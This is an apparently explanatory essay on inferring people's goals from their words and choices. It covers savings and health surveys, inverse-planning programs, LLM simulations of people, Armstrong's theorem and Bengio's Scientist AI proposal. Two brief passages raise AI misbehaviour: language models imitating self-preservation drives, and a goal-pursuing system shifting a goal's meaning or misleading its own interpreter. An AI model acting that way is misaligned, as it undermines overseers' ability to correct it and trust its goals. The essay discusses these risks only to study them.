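| Weak will or false belief | Show her a bank statement | She isn't surprised, and keeps overspending | She is surprised, and starts to save |
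| Weak will or changed goal | Ask her every month what she wants | She still wants to save, and regrets what she spent | From February on, she prefers the lessons |
| Insincerity or false belief | Pay her to guess her balance accurately | She guesses about right | She guesses far too high |
| Insincerity or changed goal | Find out what she did privately in January | She did nothing about saving | She set up a transfer, then cancelled it |
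| False belief or changed goal | Pay her to guess her balance accurately | She guesses far too high | She guesses about right |

Each test relies on further assumptions about Nora. If she has a weak will but overrates her self-control, she may decline the locked account because she thinks she doesn't need it, which would make her look insincere. She may also fit two models at once. Sheeran and Webb note that few people check their bank balances regularly, and that people seem to avoid checking because they want to keep a good opinion of themselves. If Nora doesn't look at her statements because she suspects what they show, her false belief is partly her own doing.

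Weak will and a changed goal are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose that every morning Nora wants to save money, every time she passes the shop she wants new shoes, and every evening she regrets buying them. Sheeran and Webb describe such second thoughts at the moment of acting as a revision of the goal. Nora's goal could be changing twice a day, or she could have one goal and keep failing to act on it. Asking her every hour would establish the pattern but not which description is right. Most people would say she really wants to save, because they make the normative assumption that a calm and lasting wish shows what a person wants better than a brief one does.

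Telling her sister may itself have affected what Nora did. Philosophers who treat avowals as commitments expect people to be more likely to do what they have told others they will do. But Sheeran and Webb report an exception when people intend to do something partly to be a certain kind of person. If others notice the intention, people are less likely to carry it out, because they already feel they are that kind of person. If Nora wanted to be someone who is good with money, her sister's approval may have been enough to make her feel she already was.

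### When choices are better evidence, and when words are

The main argument for trusting choices is that they require giving something up. Anyone can say she wants to save, but someone who locks her money away can't spend it. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin describe offering 710 customers of a bank in the Philippines an account they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or savings amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so its only attraction was the restriction, and 28% opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in a control group.

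The customers who accepted probably meant it when they said they wanted to save, since they agreed to restrict access to their savings to help them do it. Their choice also suggests that their earlier failure to save didn't show what they wanted. The 72% who declined are harder to interpret. Some may not have wanted to save more, while others may have trusted themselves to save without help or feared needing the money in an emergency.

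The argument for trusting what people say is that their choices depend on attention, self-control and the options available, as well as on what they want. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model to estimate what people value, gives the example of someone who believes that life is priceless but doesn't wear a seat belt. Economists have often inferred how much people value their lives from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Abdel Haq and colleagues object that people who take such jobs may be unusual, and that people are bad at judging small changes in the risk of death.

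People sometimes fail to do what they intended because they forget. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% did when their attention was divided. Conner and Norman cite several studies in which intentions predicted behaviour less well among people of lower socio-economic status, perhaps because they had fewer resources and opportunities to act on them. For example, someone who has no money left after paying the rent can't save, however much she wants to.

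Online platforms record huge numbers of choices, and many rank posts by how likely users are to click or reply. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested in 2023 whether this gives people what they say they want. They compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for each user with the latest posts from accounts the user followed, and asked users which posts they wanted to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, they report that the algorithm showed users more angry political posts and more posts hostile to the other side, and that users said they didn't prefer the political posts it chose.

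A click on an angry post may show only that the post caught someone's eye. The users' answers could also mislead, since it sounds better to say that one dislikes angry posts. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility but risked showing people mostly posts from their own side.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song report an experiment that gives a reason to trust what people say over what they do. People who were allowed to limit their future phone use spent substantially less time on social media. Like the locked savings account, such a limit makes sense only for someone who expects to use her phone more than she wants to. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, so a platform that treated all use as a sign that people want more would be wrong about a good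 part of it.

### Estimating with both records

Economists who have records of both what people say and what they do can use the words to interpret the choices without taking the words literally. In *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) use survey answers to sort people into types, then look at what each type did. For example, one job-seeker says she has a 90% chance of taking a job whatever it pays, while another says 90% if the wage is high and 10% if it is low. Both may be exaggerating, but their answers still show that they differ in how much they care about pay.

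The study's main example is how poor health affects whether older Americans work. Comparing ill people with healthy ones isn't enough, because people who later became ill were already less likely to have a job. Some invented numbers show how the answers help. Suppose a survey asks workers what they would do if their health became poor:

| Answer | Share of workers | Become ill | Out of work, among the ill |
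|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd keep working" | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| "I'd stop" | 50% | 30% | 40% |

Among the ill, people who said they would stop outnumber the others by three to one, so 35% of the ill are out of work. If everyone became ill, the two groups would be the same size, and the figure would be 30%. In general, the share of people who would be out of work in a given state of health is

the sum, over all answers, of P(answer) × P(out of work | that answer and that state of health).

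In the invented survey, only 40% of the ill people who said they would stop did so. Their answers overstated how many would stop, but this doesn't distort the result, because the calculation uses the answers only to tell the groups apart.

The method assumes that the same hidden traits, such as a taste for leisure, influence both what people say and what they do. Apart from the illness itself, these traits must also account for every difference that affects whether people work between those who become ill and those who don't. People with different traits must give different answers, and every kind of answer must occur among both the ill and the healthy.

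If these assumptions fail, the answers may be useless. Suppose the workers who would stop are embarrassed to admit it and say they would keep working. Everyone then gives the same answer, and the researcher gets 35% again, with no sign that anything is wrong. Méango and colleagues prove that if the answers sort people only roughly, the range of possible results is usually as wide as it would be without a survey, even when the researcher knows what each person said and did.

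The traits must also stay the same between the survey and the choice. The method could work for Nora if she has a weak will and overrates herself, as long as people with more self-control answer differently. It would fail if she insincerely gave the same answers as a keen saver, or if her goal changed after the survey.

Often the answers and the choices come from different people. In the example, the researcher would then know that a quarter of the ill had said they would keep working and that 35% of the ill were out of work, but not how many people were in both groups. If everyone out of work had said they would stop, the figure for the whole population would be 23%. If all the ill people who had said they would keep working had stopped, it would be 57%. This range is still much narrower than the 7% to 87% possible without a survey. If the researcher also assumes that people who say they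 would stop are at least as likely to stop as people who say they would keep working, the range narrows to between 23% and 35%.

Méango and colleagues applied the method to Americans aged 50 to 65. In 2016, a survey asked some of them how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor, and in 2018 it recorded their health and whether they were working. The estimated effect of poor health on the chance of being out of work was:

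| Evidence | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Answers alone | 24.2 |
| Choices alone | 15.8 |
| Both, linked person by person | 13.8 |

The last estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 4.2 points. When the researchers treated the answers and choices as separate samples linked only by gender, the effect could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 points. They conclude that people's exaggeration was a bigger problem than the differences between those who became ill and those who didn't. But they add that this conclusion depends on their assumptions, which the similarity of the last two estimates doesn't confirm.

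All these estimates concern what people would do, which may not be what they want. On average, workers aged 60 to 65 gave themselves a 54% chance of being out of work if their health was poor, while the estimate from choices alone was 36%. Some may have misjudged how they would feel about working while ill. Others may have wanted to stop, as they had said, but found they couldn't afford to.

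## Computer models that infer goals from words

People work out one another's goals from conversation every day, and programs can now do this too in some settings. Programs are easier to study than people, because someone has to choose the assumptions that link a speaker's words to her mind. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that goals can't be inferred without assumptions of this kind, so when a program finds the right goal, at least one of its assumptions presumably made that possible.

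Many of these programs use inverse planning, a method that Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set out in 2009. Ordinary planning starts with a goal and some beliefs and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with what someone did and asks which goals and beliefs would have made it likely. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, give a general statement of the method. In its simplest form, when the person also speaks, it comes to

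P(goal, beliefs | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, beliefs) × P(actions | goal, beliefs) × P(words | goal, beliefs).

The sign ∝ means the program calculates the right-hand side for every combination of goal and beliefs, then scales the results so they add up to 1. Nora's neighbour used the same rule to compare two latent agent models. The middle factor contains an assumption about how people decide, and the last factor is the reporting model.

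Most of these programs assume that people usually choose better options over worse ones but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its worth to the person), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Suppose Nora is choosing between coffee and tea, the drink she wants is worth 1 and the other 0, and β is 2. She takes the drink she wants with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, and seeing her take coffee multiplies the odds that she wants coffee by e², about 7.4. If β were −2, the same choice would divide the odds by 7.4, so the program would infer that she probably wants tea. The three systems described next use only positive values of β, which rules out in advance the possibility that Nora tends to choose the drink she doesn't want.

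### Booking a flight

In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) had pairs of online workers play a flight-booking game. One worker, the traveller, saw a randomly chosen set of preferences about eight features of a flight, such as airline and price. The other, the assistant, saw three flights and the traveller's typed request, and tried to book the flight the traveller liked best. Each game had six rounds with the same preferences, and the pair earned more if the assistant could choose correctly without asking again.

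A request for "the JetBlue flight" might describe what the traveller likes, or it might just be a handy way to point out one flight of the three. The program's reporting model mixes the two possibilities:

P(words | preferences) = α × P(words, if pointing out the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(words, if describing preferences).

An invented example shows how much the inference depends on α. Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive, so it suits both a traveller who likes JetBlue and one who likes expensive flights. If they are only pointing to the flight (α = 1), each might say "JetBlue" half the time, so the request leaves the odds between them unchanged. If they are only describing their preferences (α = 0), the JetBlue fan might say it 80% of the time and the other traveller 10%, so the request multiplies the odds in favour of the JetBlue fan by 8. With α at 0.5, the value Lin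 and colleagues used, these probabilities average to 65% and 30%, and the request multiplies the odds by about 2.2.

After reading the requests, the program had to pick the traveller's favourite from new sets of three flights:

| How the program reads requests | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Only as pointing out a flight | 52.8% |
| Only as describing preferences | 57.8% |
| As a mixture | 59.1% |

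Guessing would give 33%. A program that knew three of the eight preferences exactly, and nothing about the other five, would get about 60%.

The 6.3-point gain from the top row to the bottom row came from a better reporting model, not from adding words to observed choices. The program never saw the traveller choose. It had to guess the flight from the request, which it could do about 74% of the time. Even the better model was too simple. The program would have scored 62.9% if someone who knew the answers had told it which of the two readings to use in each round.

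Requests also became less useful as a game went on, because travellers kept mentioning the same few strong preferences. But each new flight they pointed out gave some information about all eight features.

Lin and colleagues could score the program because they had assigned the travellers' preferences themselves. The travellers had good reason to be clear, and the test used only the 91 highest-scoring games out of 813. Someone booking her own flight may want things she can't put into words or would rather not admit.

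### Asking for a key

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that uses a person's actions as well as her words to infer her goal. In a maze, the person wants one of four coloured gems, and a robot assistant has to work out which one and help her get it. Locked doors open only with keys of the same colour. The person might ask for the red key when there are three red keys, but perhaps only one of them would help her in the part of the maze she has been walking towards.

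The program assumes that she has worked out a plan for both of them, follows her own part of it, and sometimes mentions a few of the important steps. A language model estimates how likely she would be to express those steps in the words she used. The researchers also tried the program in a simulated household, where the goals were tasks such as setting the table. The program gave the right goal these probabilities on average:

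| Evidence | Maze | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Actions alone were little help in the maze, since guessing among four gems would give a probability of 0.25. Yet adding them to the words raised the probability from 0.55 to 0.74, higher than the 0.67 people averaged on the same problems. An ambiguous action and an ambiguous sentence can therefore point to a goal together when neither does alone. The researchers wrote the problems to include ambiguous actions and requests, so the figures don't measure how much words add in ordinary life.

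Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had the program ignore its own actions and infer the person's goal only from what she did and said. The program assumes that she planned for both of them, so if it counted its own actions as part of her plan, it would infer from standing still that she wanted a gem she could reach without help.

The program's reporting model treats whatever the speaker says as part of a plan she is really following, so it doesn't allow for deceit. If she asked for the red key to draw attention away from the gem she wanted, the program could assign a high probability to the wrong goal.

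### Judging claims about beliefs

In both of these games, people could see everything that mattered, so the programs didn't have to infer beliefs. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, hid the keys in boxes. A player who walks past one box to open another reveals something about where she thinks the key is, if the observer has some idea which gem she wants. The program therefore infers her goal and beliefs together.

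One group of participants watched animations of the player and wrote sentences about her beliefs, and other participants rated how likely some of these sentences were to be true. To rate the same sentences, the program first translates each one into a claim about probabilities. It takes "She believes the key is in box 3" to mean that she gives this a probability of at least 75%. The threshold is 20% for "might" and 95% for "must". The researchers chose the thresholds that best fitted people's ratings. As Manski noted, people differ widely in what they mean by such phrases, so one set of thresholds can only describe an average speaker.

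In one animation, the player walks away from box 3, finds box 2 empty and then heads back towards box 3. At first, people thought it fairly likely that she believed box 3 was empty. When she turned back, they thought this less likely and became confident that she considered box 3 more promising than box 1, which she had passed up. The program's ratings changed in the same way. Across all the animations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.76. The correlation was 0.10 for a version that assumed the player always knew where the keys were, and 0.52 for the best result from GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2024.

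These sentences are observers' claims, not self-reports. A program could translate "I think the key might be in box 3" in the same way, but it would also need a rule about when players tell the truth. The player was an animated character whose moves the researchers had chosen, so she had no actual beliefs to identify. The correlation measures how closely the program reproduces the way people interpret others.

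### Helping or hindering

Zhang and colleagues built AutoToM to handle any story without experts designing a model for it. The program uses a language model to pick out the relevant facts, suggest possible goals and beliefs, and estimate each probability in the calculation. AutoToM averaged 81% correct on five sets of test questions about what characters think and want. GPT-4o, the language model inside it, averaged 63% when it answered the questions directly.

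AutoToM gives a language model plain-English instructions for judging how likely a speaker's words are. If the speaker wants to help, the model should treat her words as likely when they match her belief and unlikely when they don't. If she wants to hinder, it should do the reverse.

Suppose Nora can't find her umbrella, and her flatmate Leo says it's in the hall. He may want to help her, or he may want to borrow the umbrella himself. He may believe that it is in the hall or in the car. Nora starts out thinking the four combinations equally likely. The probabilities in the third column are invented, but they follow AutoToM's rule:

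| Leo wants to | Leo believes it is in | Chance he says "hall" | Probability after he says it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | The hall | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Help | The car | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Hinder | The hall | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Hinder | The car | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Nora can now be 90% sure that Leo is either helpful and thinking of the hall or unhelpful and thinking of the car. But she still gives even odds on what he believes and on what he wants, because she would need to know one to infer the other from his words.

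Evidence from outside the conversation lets Nora infer Leo's belief or his goal from his answer. If she is already 95% sure that he wants to help, his answer makes her 86% sure that he believes the umbrella is in the hall. If she knows he saw it in the car, his answer makes her 90% sure that he wants to hinder her. AutoToM gets such evidence from the rest of the story, for example when a character moves an object away from where someone else wants it. Interpreting that move requires another rule, which the researchers also wrote into the instructions.

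The rule does well on stories whose writers make the same assumption about speakers. In a test that includes conversations and asks about beliefs and social goals, AutoToM got 81% right and GPT-4o got 64%. But people often speak for reasons other than helping or hindering someone. Nora says "rain" to keep her skin condition private, not to help or hinder her neighbour, and the instructions for judging utterances don't cover that motive.

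### Preferences that nobody states

A natural comparison is with programs that get no statement of preference at all. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, built a test in simulated homes. A model sees three episodes of someone's behaviour and then receives a vague instruction, such as to prepare an apple, in a new scene. It has to name the preference that applies, for instance that this person washes fruit before cutting it. In the study's latest version, GPT-5.5, working from written logs of the actions, named the right preference this often:

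| | With the three episodes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Where things go and how to handle them | 92.5% | 82.0% |
| What order to do tasks in | 78.0% | 18.7% |
| Average | 85.3% | 50.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to work from video, averaged 57.7% with the episodes and 23.1% without them.

The top row shows how much a model can guess before it sees the person do anything. GPT-5.5 could guess most rules about storage and handling from the instruction and the scene, presumably because so much writing describes how people usually run a home. It had no such defaults for the order of tasks, so it needed to see the person's behaviour to infer those rules.

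Xu and colleagues also measured how much telling the model the preference would improve its plans. They counted how many steps someone would have to add, remove or replace to correct each plan. For rules about storage and handling, where a correct plan had about 16 steps, GPT-5.5's plans needed 6.1 corrections when it planned directly from the episodes, 2.4 when it first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and 0.1 when the researchers supplied the true preference. A truthful self-report that the model fully understood would help as much as the preference the researchers supplied.

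However, a preference in this test is a rule that the simulated behaviour follows. The simulated people never intend to wash the fruit and then forget, so a model that infers a rule from their behaviour never has to distinguish between people following their wishes and people failing to.

### Language models as judges of what people want

Researchers have also used language models to simulate particular people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 people from interviews with them. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses simulated adults to assess Canada's AI strategy, the simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If people gave the same answer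 both times on 80% of questions, the simulations would have matched them on 68%.

That is good evidence that an interview helps predict what someone will say in a survey, but it doesn't show that either one describes the person accurately. If Nora says in both an interview and a later survey that she wants to save money, a good simulation of her will produce the same answer, even if she is weak-willed or was insincere both times. Later work often uses the same standard. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), for example, compares simulations based only on demographic details with ones that also use survey answers, and checks both against what real participants said about retirement.

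Abdel Haq and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict what people in general want. They wrote 28 life stories, varied details such as income and age at death, and showed pairs to about 3,000 Americans, asking which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 made the same choices before the researchers had published any results, so it couldn't have learned the answers from those results.

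| Comparison | Correlation between choices | Approximate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 and a person | 0.33 to 0.36 | 66% to 68% |
| The same person four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 therefore predicted a stranger's choice better than another stranger did, partly because people are inconsistent. The researchers estimate that people chose as if at random 30% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so less than 10% of the time. The researchers also estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the life that most people preferred in 86% to 92% of pairs. When it could not reason first, the values it put on a longer life and on hardship at work were within 50% of people's own.

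But on average, about 20% of people really preferred the life that the majority rejected. GPT-5.4 did no better when the researchers told it the person's age, gender and family situation, or even added her answers to eight questions about her attitudes. They write that they cannot establish whether language models can reveal the preferences of specific individuals. GPT-5.4 could give Nora's neighbour a sensible starting guess about her, but he would still need evidence about Nora herself.

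### Why the guesses are so good

Armstrong has offered two explanations of why people and language models succeed at something his theorem seems to rule out. In the first, which concerns people, he suggests that everyone has a built-in ability to estimate what others want, and another that uses those estimates to predict what others will do. Evolution tends to reuse what it already has, so these abilities vary little from person to person. When Nora and her neighbour watch Leo, they come to similar conclusions about his goals. Leo uses the same ability to interpret his own behaviour, with the advantage of knowing his own deliberations, and comes to a similar conclusion. The predictions tend to be right because the two abilities evolved together.

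This answers the objection that people often agree when others tell them what they want. Leo's agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because he reached his view by the same method. Armstrong accepts that anyone who assumes this shared method can infer preferences from behaviour. He adds that the method works well only in familiar situations and varies somewhat between people and cultures.

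Programmers rely on their own sense of what people want, often without noticing. Armstrong gives the example of a team training a program to detect clickbait. The team collects articles that people click on but don't really want to read, then adjusts the program until its results look reasonable. Both steps depend on the programmers' judgment of what readers want, although the work may feel to them like ordinary debugging.

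His second explanation concerns language models, which learn from text full of people attributing motives to one another. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had questioned the theorem's practical importance by citing a game that Garry Kasparov won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong agreed, but replied that he had tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and had sometimes failed.

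Armstrong then told GPT-3, an early language model, that Kasparov had made a poor queen move, and asked whether he really wanted to win. When the opponent was Deep Blue and the prize was $700,000, GPT-3 answered that he did. When the opponent was his young daughter, whom he was encouraging to play, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. The move was the same, so the difference came from what GPT-3 had learned about prize money and children. Armstrong concluded that language models can supply the normative assumptions that are missing according to the theorem. His test was informal, and the second prompt gave away part of the answer by mentioning that Kasparov was encouraging his daughter.

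One reader repeated the test. A model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback gave similar answers, but an earlier model without such training gave a wide range of unhelpful ones. If the feedback caused the difference, some of the assumptions may come from the people who gave it and the instructions they were given.

### Do the words mean the same to the machine?

Armstrong himself raised a doubt about grounding, the connection between words and what they stand for. A language model might write sensibly about human flourishing while an AI system built on it pursues something else under that name. People also have no definition of flourishing that covers every future situation, so the system would have to extend the idea the way people would.

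A reader thought this would be a minor problem, because a model that learns the patterns of text also learns about the world. For example, "dogs are mammals" appears in text more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Armstrong replied that the trouble starts when a system pursues a goal stated in words. "Ensure human flourishing" is easier to achieve if the meaning of "flourishing" can shift, so the system is under pressure to let it shift. The reader answered that this could happen only if the part pursuing the goal also controlled the part interpreting the words. Armstrong thought that even if the two were separate, the part pursuing the goal could learn to mislead the part interpreting the words.

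Recent results support the reader's view that models understand descriptions of ordinary human wants. GPT-5.4's choices between lives would be hard to explain if it had learned only which words sound pleasant. The results don't settle the dispute about pressure, because nobody was rewarding GPT-5.4 for making people's preferences easy to satisfy.

### Success and the theorem

If the maze assistant were inverted, with a negative β and every goal reversed, it would fit the same actions and words. It would fail the researchers' test only because their answer key lists the goals that the original version infers.

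The answer keys in these studies already depend on the assumption that people usually try to get what they want. Lin and colleagues gave travellers a set of preferences, rewarded them for getting suitable flights, and took it for granted that they were trying to get those flights. Nobody would doubt that, but a high score can't confirm the assumption when the scoring depends on it. The scores can support the factual parts of a reporting model, such as the assumption that travellers tend to mention what matters most to them. That assumption could have turned out to be false, and researchers can improve it with more data.

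Another of Armstrong's readers compared values to the files on a computer. Someone could use an argument like the theorem's to prove that computers have no files, since nothing in the physics of a disk marks where one begins. Yet people define a file as roughly what appears when they open a file viewer. In the same way, the reader suggested, it is enough to say that people's actions serve their values better than most alternatives would. This is a reasonable use of the word "values", and it is also a normative assumption. Armstrong has noticed that such disputes often end with one side saying that a conclusion needs an assumption and the other that the assumption is obviously true, at which point they have little left to disagree about.

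The success of these programs is therefore consistent with the theorem. It shows that the assumptions people already make about each other are specific enough for a program to use and, among cooperative speakers in familiar situations, good enough to narrow down what someone wants.

The study of life stories rests on an easily missed assumption about which influences on people's choices are preferences. People's choices depended on income, longevity and, slightly, which story they saw first. Abdel Haq and colleagues count the first two effects as preferences and the third as a bias. GPT-5.4 matched the direction of people's responses to income and longevity, but when it chose without reasoning, the order of the stories affected it about five times as strongly as it affected people, and in the opposite direction. Anyone who counted the order effect as a preference would conclude that GPT-5.4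 had badly misjudged what people want. No one can tell from the choices alone which effects are preferences, though hardly any readers will think the researchers sorted them wrongly.

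## A world model that treats every statement as something someone said

The flight-booking and maze programs worked in small settings, where researchers could write down how speakers choose their words. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that learns from all kinds of text how statements relate to the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI. It would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

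A language model that learns to continue human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. To avoid this safety risk, a Scientist AI would try to explain the writing instead, and would have no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal version, in which a sentence expressing a goal is evidence about whoever wrote it. This design treats a self-report as behaviour to be explained, and one possible explanation is that the report is true.

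The main component, the Predictor, would take any yes-or-no question about the world and return a probability. The correct answer is, by definition, the probability given by an ideal Bayesian reasoner who starts with a broad prior that favours simple causal models and updates on the whole dataset. Developers would train the Predictor to match that answer as closely as possible, and would never reward it for what happens after someone reads its predictions.

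### Two kinds of record

Every record in the dataset must be either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named person or organisation said something, along with the source, place of publication and time. Nearly all ordinary writing belongs to the second category. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the dataset does not record whether a contested claim is true and leaves that question to the Predictor.

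Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record would be that the website stated this in 2025, which is true even if the Earth is not accelerating upward. The Predictor should give the claim itself a probability near zero, because it conflicts with most of the other data.

Remarks that are neither true nor false get the same treatment, so "Hello!" becomes the fact that someone said "Hello!" Bengio and colleagues handle preferences in two ways. One passage turns "Red is the best color" into the statement that Bengio said so, and another turns it into the statement that he prefers red. These aren't equivalent, since he might say it only to please a child with a red bicycle. By their definition of a record, only what he said can go into the dataset, and what he prefers is a hypothesis.

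### The claim as one of its own explanations

A system that learns from communication acts alone might learn only what people tend to say. The design therefore includes an Explainer, which proposes hidden statements that might account for a record. The Predictor then gives each statement a probability. Whenever someone makes a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. For example, if a newspaper reports that a bridge has closed, one proposed explanation must be that the bridge has closed.

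Bengio and colleagues don't work through a case in which someone makes a claim about her own goals, so the following example and its numbers are invented. Ruth, a local councillor, posts on her website, "I want the clinic to stay open." The record is that Ruth posted this sentence there on 3 March. The hidden statements that might help to explain it include:

- Ruth wants the clinic to stay open.
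- Ruth wants to be re-elected.
- Ruth believes that most voters want the clinic to stay open.
- Most voters do want it to stay open.
- Ruth wrote the post herself.

On the sincere explanation, Ruth posted the sentence because she wants the clinic to stay open. On the electoral explanation, she doesn't care about the clinic, but she wants to be re-elected and believes voters want to keep it open. She could have both motives, but the pure cases are easier to compare.

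The rule guarantees that the Explainer will propose that Ruth wants the clinic open, but not that it will propose anything about her re-election. Without that alternative, the Predictor could overrate her sincerity. The rule also depends on her wording. If she had posted "Save our clinic!", she would have made no claim about herself, so the Explainer wouldn't have to consider what she wants, though it often might.

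### Records that shift the odds

Suppose the sincere and electoral explanations start out equally likely. As with Nora's neighbour, each record multiplies the odds by the ratio of its chances under the two explanations:

| Record | Chance if sincere | Chance if electoral | Odds of sincerity multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth posts the sentence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| She repeats it in ten speeches before the election | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
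| A poll finds that most voters want the clinic | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2/3 |
| A year later, most voters want it closed, and she votes to fund it anyway | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |
| A former assistant tells a reporter that she never cared about it | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1/4 |

The early poll counts against Ruth's sincerity, although it isn't about her. The electoral explanation requires her to believe that voters want the clinic, and she is more likely to believe this if they do. Her later vote counts strongly in her favour, because someone who cared only about re-election would probably have done what the voters wanted. Given the first four records, the probability that she is sincere is 82%. Adding the assistant's remark lowers it to 54%.

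The assistant's remark is also a communication act, so it needs hidden explanations of its own. If Ruth had sacked him, he might say the same thing whatever she wanted, so his remark should hardly change the odds. Newspaper articles that merely quote her post don't change them.

Some rival explanations would fit all five records. Perhaps Ruth votes for the clinic against voters' wishes only because she thinks they reward politicians who stick to unpopular principles. Years of volunteering there after she left politics would count against this explanation. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no record of what she says or does could count against the explanation that she wants the clinic closed and always acts against her own wishes.

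Only the prior could separate the inverted Ruth from the sincere Ruth, and its preference for simple models barely separates them. Bengio and colleagues don't discuss this theorem in the formal paper, although Mindermann co-wrote the 2025 proposal, but one of their arguments helps. They expect the system to learn what a hidden statement means from everything the statement helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations and contradictions. People who write about wants nearly always assume that someone who wants a thing tends to pursue it. A system that learned the word "wants" from them should give the inverted Ruth a very low probability. It would then have learned the normative assumption from human writing, as Armstrong thought GPT-3 had.

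### Facts with many witnesses and goals with one

The formal paper also assumes that, with enough data, the best causal models will explain statements largely by facts about the world, and not just by other statements. Bengio and colleagues give informal arguments for this assumption and say it needs testing. One fact can account for many statements. If a compound has a certain property, chemists in different countries will report it, and a model that left out the property would need a separate explanation for each report.

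They don't test this assumption on private goals. They count as factual any property of the world that isn't an act of communication, including mental states, so Ruth's wish to be re-elected is as factual as her wish to save the clinic. Explaining her post by either wish would satisfy the assumption, so the assumption gives no reason to favour the wish she claimed to have.

The argument from many reports is also weaker for goals. Suppose that stating that a compound melts at 80°C takes 20 bits and shortens the description of each laboratory's report by 5 bits. After fifty reports, the hypothesis has saved 230 bits overall. If Ruth posts about the clinic fifty times, the hypothesis that she wants it open might save just as much, but so might the hypothesis that she has decided to campaign on it, because all fifty posts have the same author. Fifty chemists are unlikely to share a reason for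 reporting the same wrong melting point, but Ruth's reason for posting on Monday probably still applies on Tuesday. Chemists can also measure the melting point and so add a factual observation to the dataset, which nobody can do for a wish.

Still, Ruth's goals affect more than her posts. If she cares about the clinic, that could explain how she votes, where she donates, what she tells her husband and how she spends her Saturdays. A goal with such wide effects is more like the melting point, because one hidden fact explains records from many settings.

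How much such records help depends on what the rival explanation predicts. Ruth's vote against the voters' wishes is good evidence because the electoral explanation makes it unlikely. The vote would probably reach the dataset as a communication act, such as the council's minutes, but many people can witness a vote. Her husband's testimony helps if he has seen her do things she didn't expect to become public, but it adds little if he only repeats what she told him. Her consistency over time helps if her incentives have changed, but ten years of identical speeches in a town that loves its clinic would fit either explanation.

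The system could also learn from other politicians. If most councillors who post such things before an election drop the cause after losing their seats, that should lower the probability that Ruth is sincere. The Predictor would then have learned from data part of the reporting model that Nora's neighbour had to guess. But this assumes that what politicians do later shows what they wanted earlier, and some may have cared about the cause and then changed their minds.

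The assumption is therefore most useful for lasting goals that people pursue in many settings, and much less useful for a passing wish that leaves a single trace, such as whatever made Nora pick up her umbrella. It helps even less with people's stated reasons. If everyone shares a false theory, as the shoppers in the stocking experiment may have, that theory can account for their statements as simply as a fact can. The dataset would need records of experiments like that one to show that the theory was wrong.

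### A probability as the final answer

Bengio and colleagues list intentions, thoughts and beliefs among the things that nobody can observe, and say that the best anyone can generally do is infer how probable they are. They don't claim that their system could settle what someone wants. More computing power would bring the Predictor closer to the ideal reasoner's probability, which needn't be close to 0 or 1. If the ideal reasoner would give a 54% probability that Ruth is sincere, then 54% is the correct output and 95% is overconfident, even if she is sincere.

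They point out that a statement about such a probability is either true or false. "Given this dataset, the probability that Ruth is sincere is below 60%" is a mathematical claim, which the system could in principle get right without access to her mind. But whether the claim is true depends on the prior as well as the data. A reasoner who started with odds of 4 to 1 against a politician's sincerity would put the probability that Ruth is sincere at about 23% after seeing the same five records.

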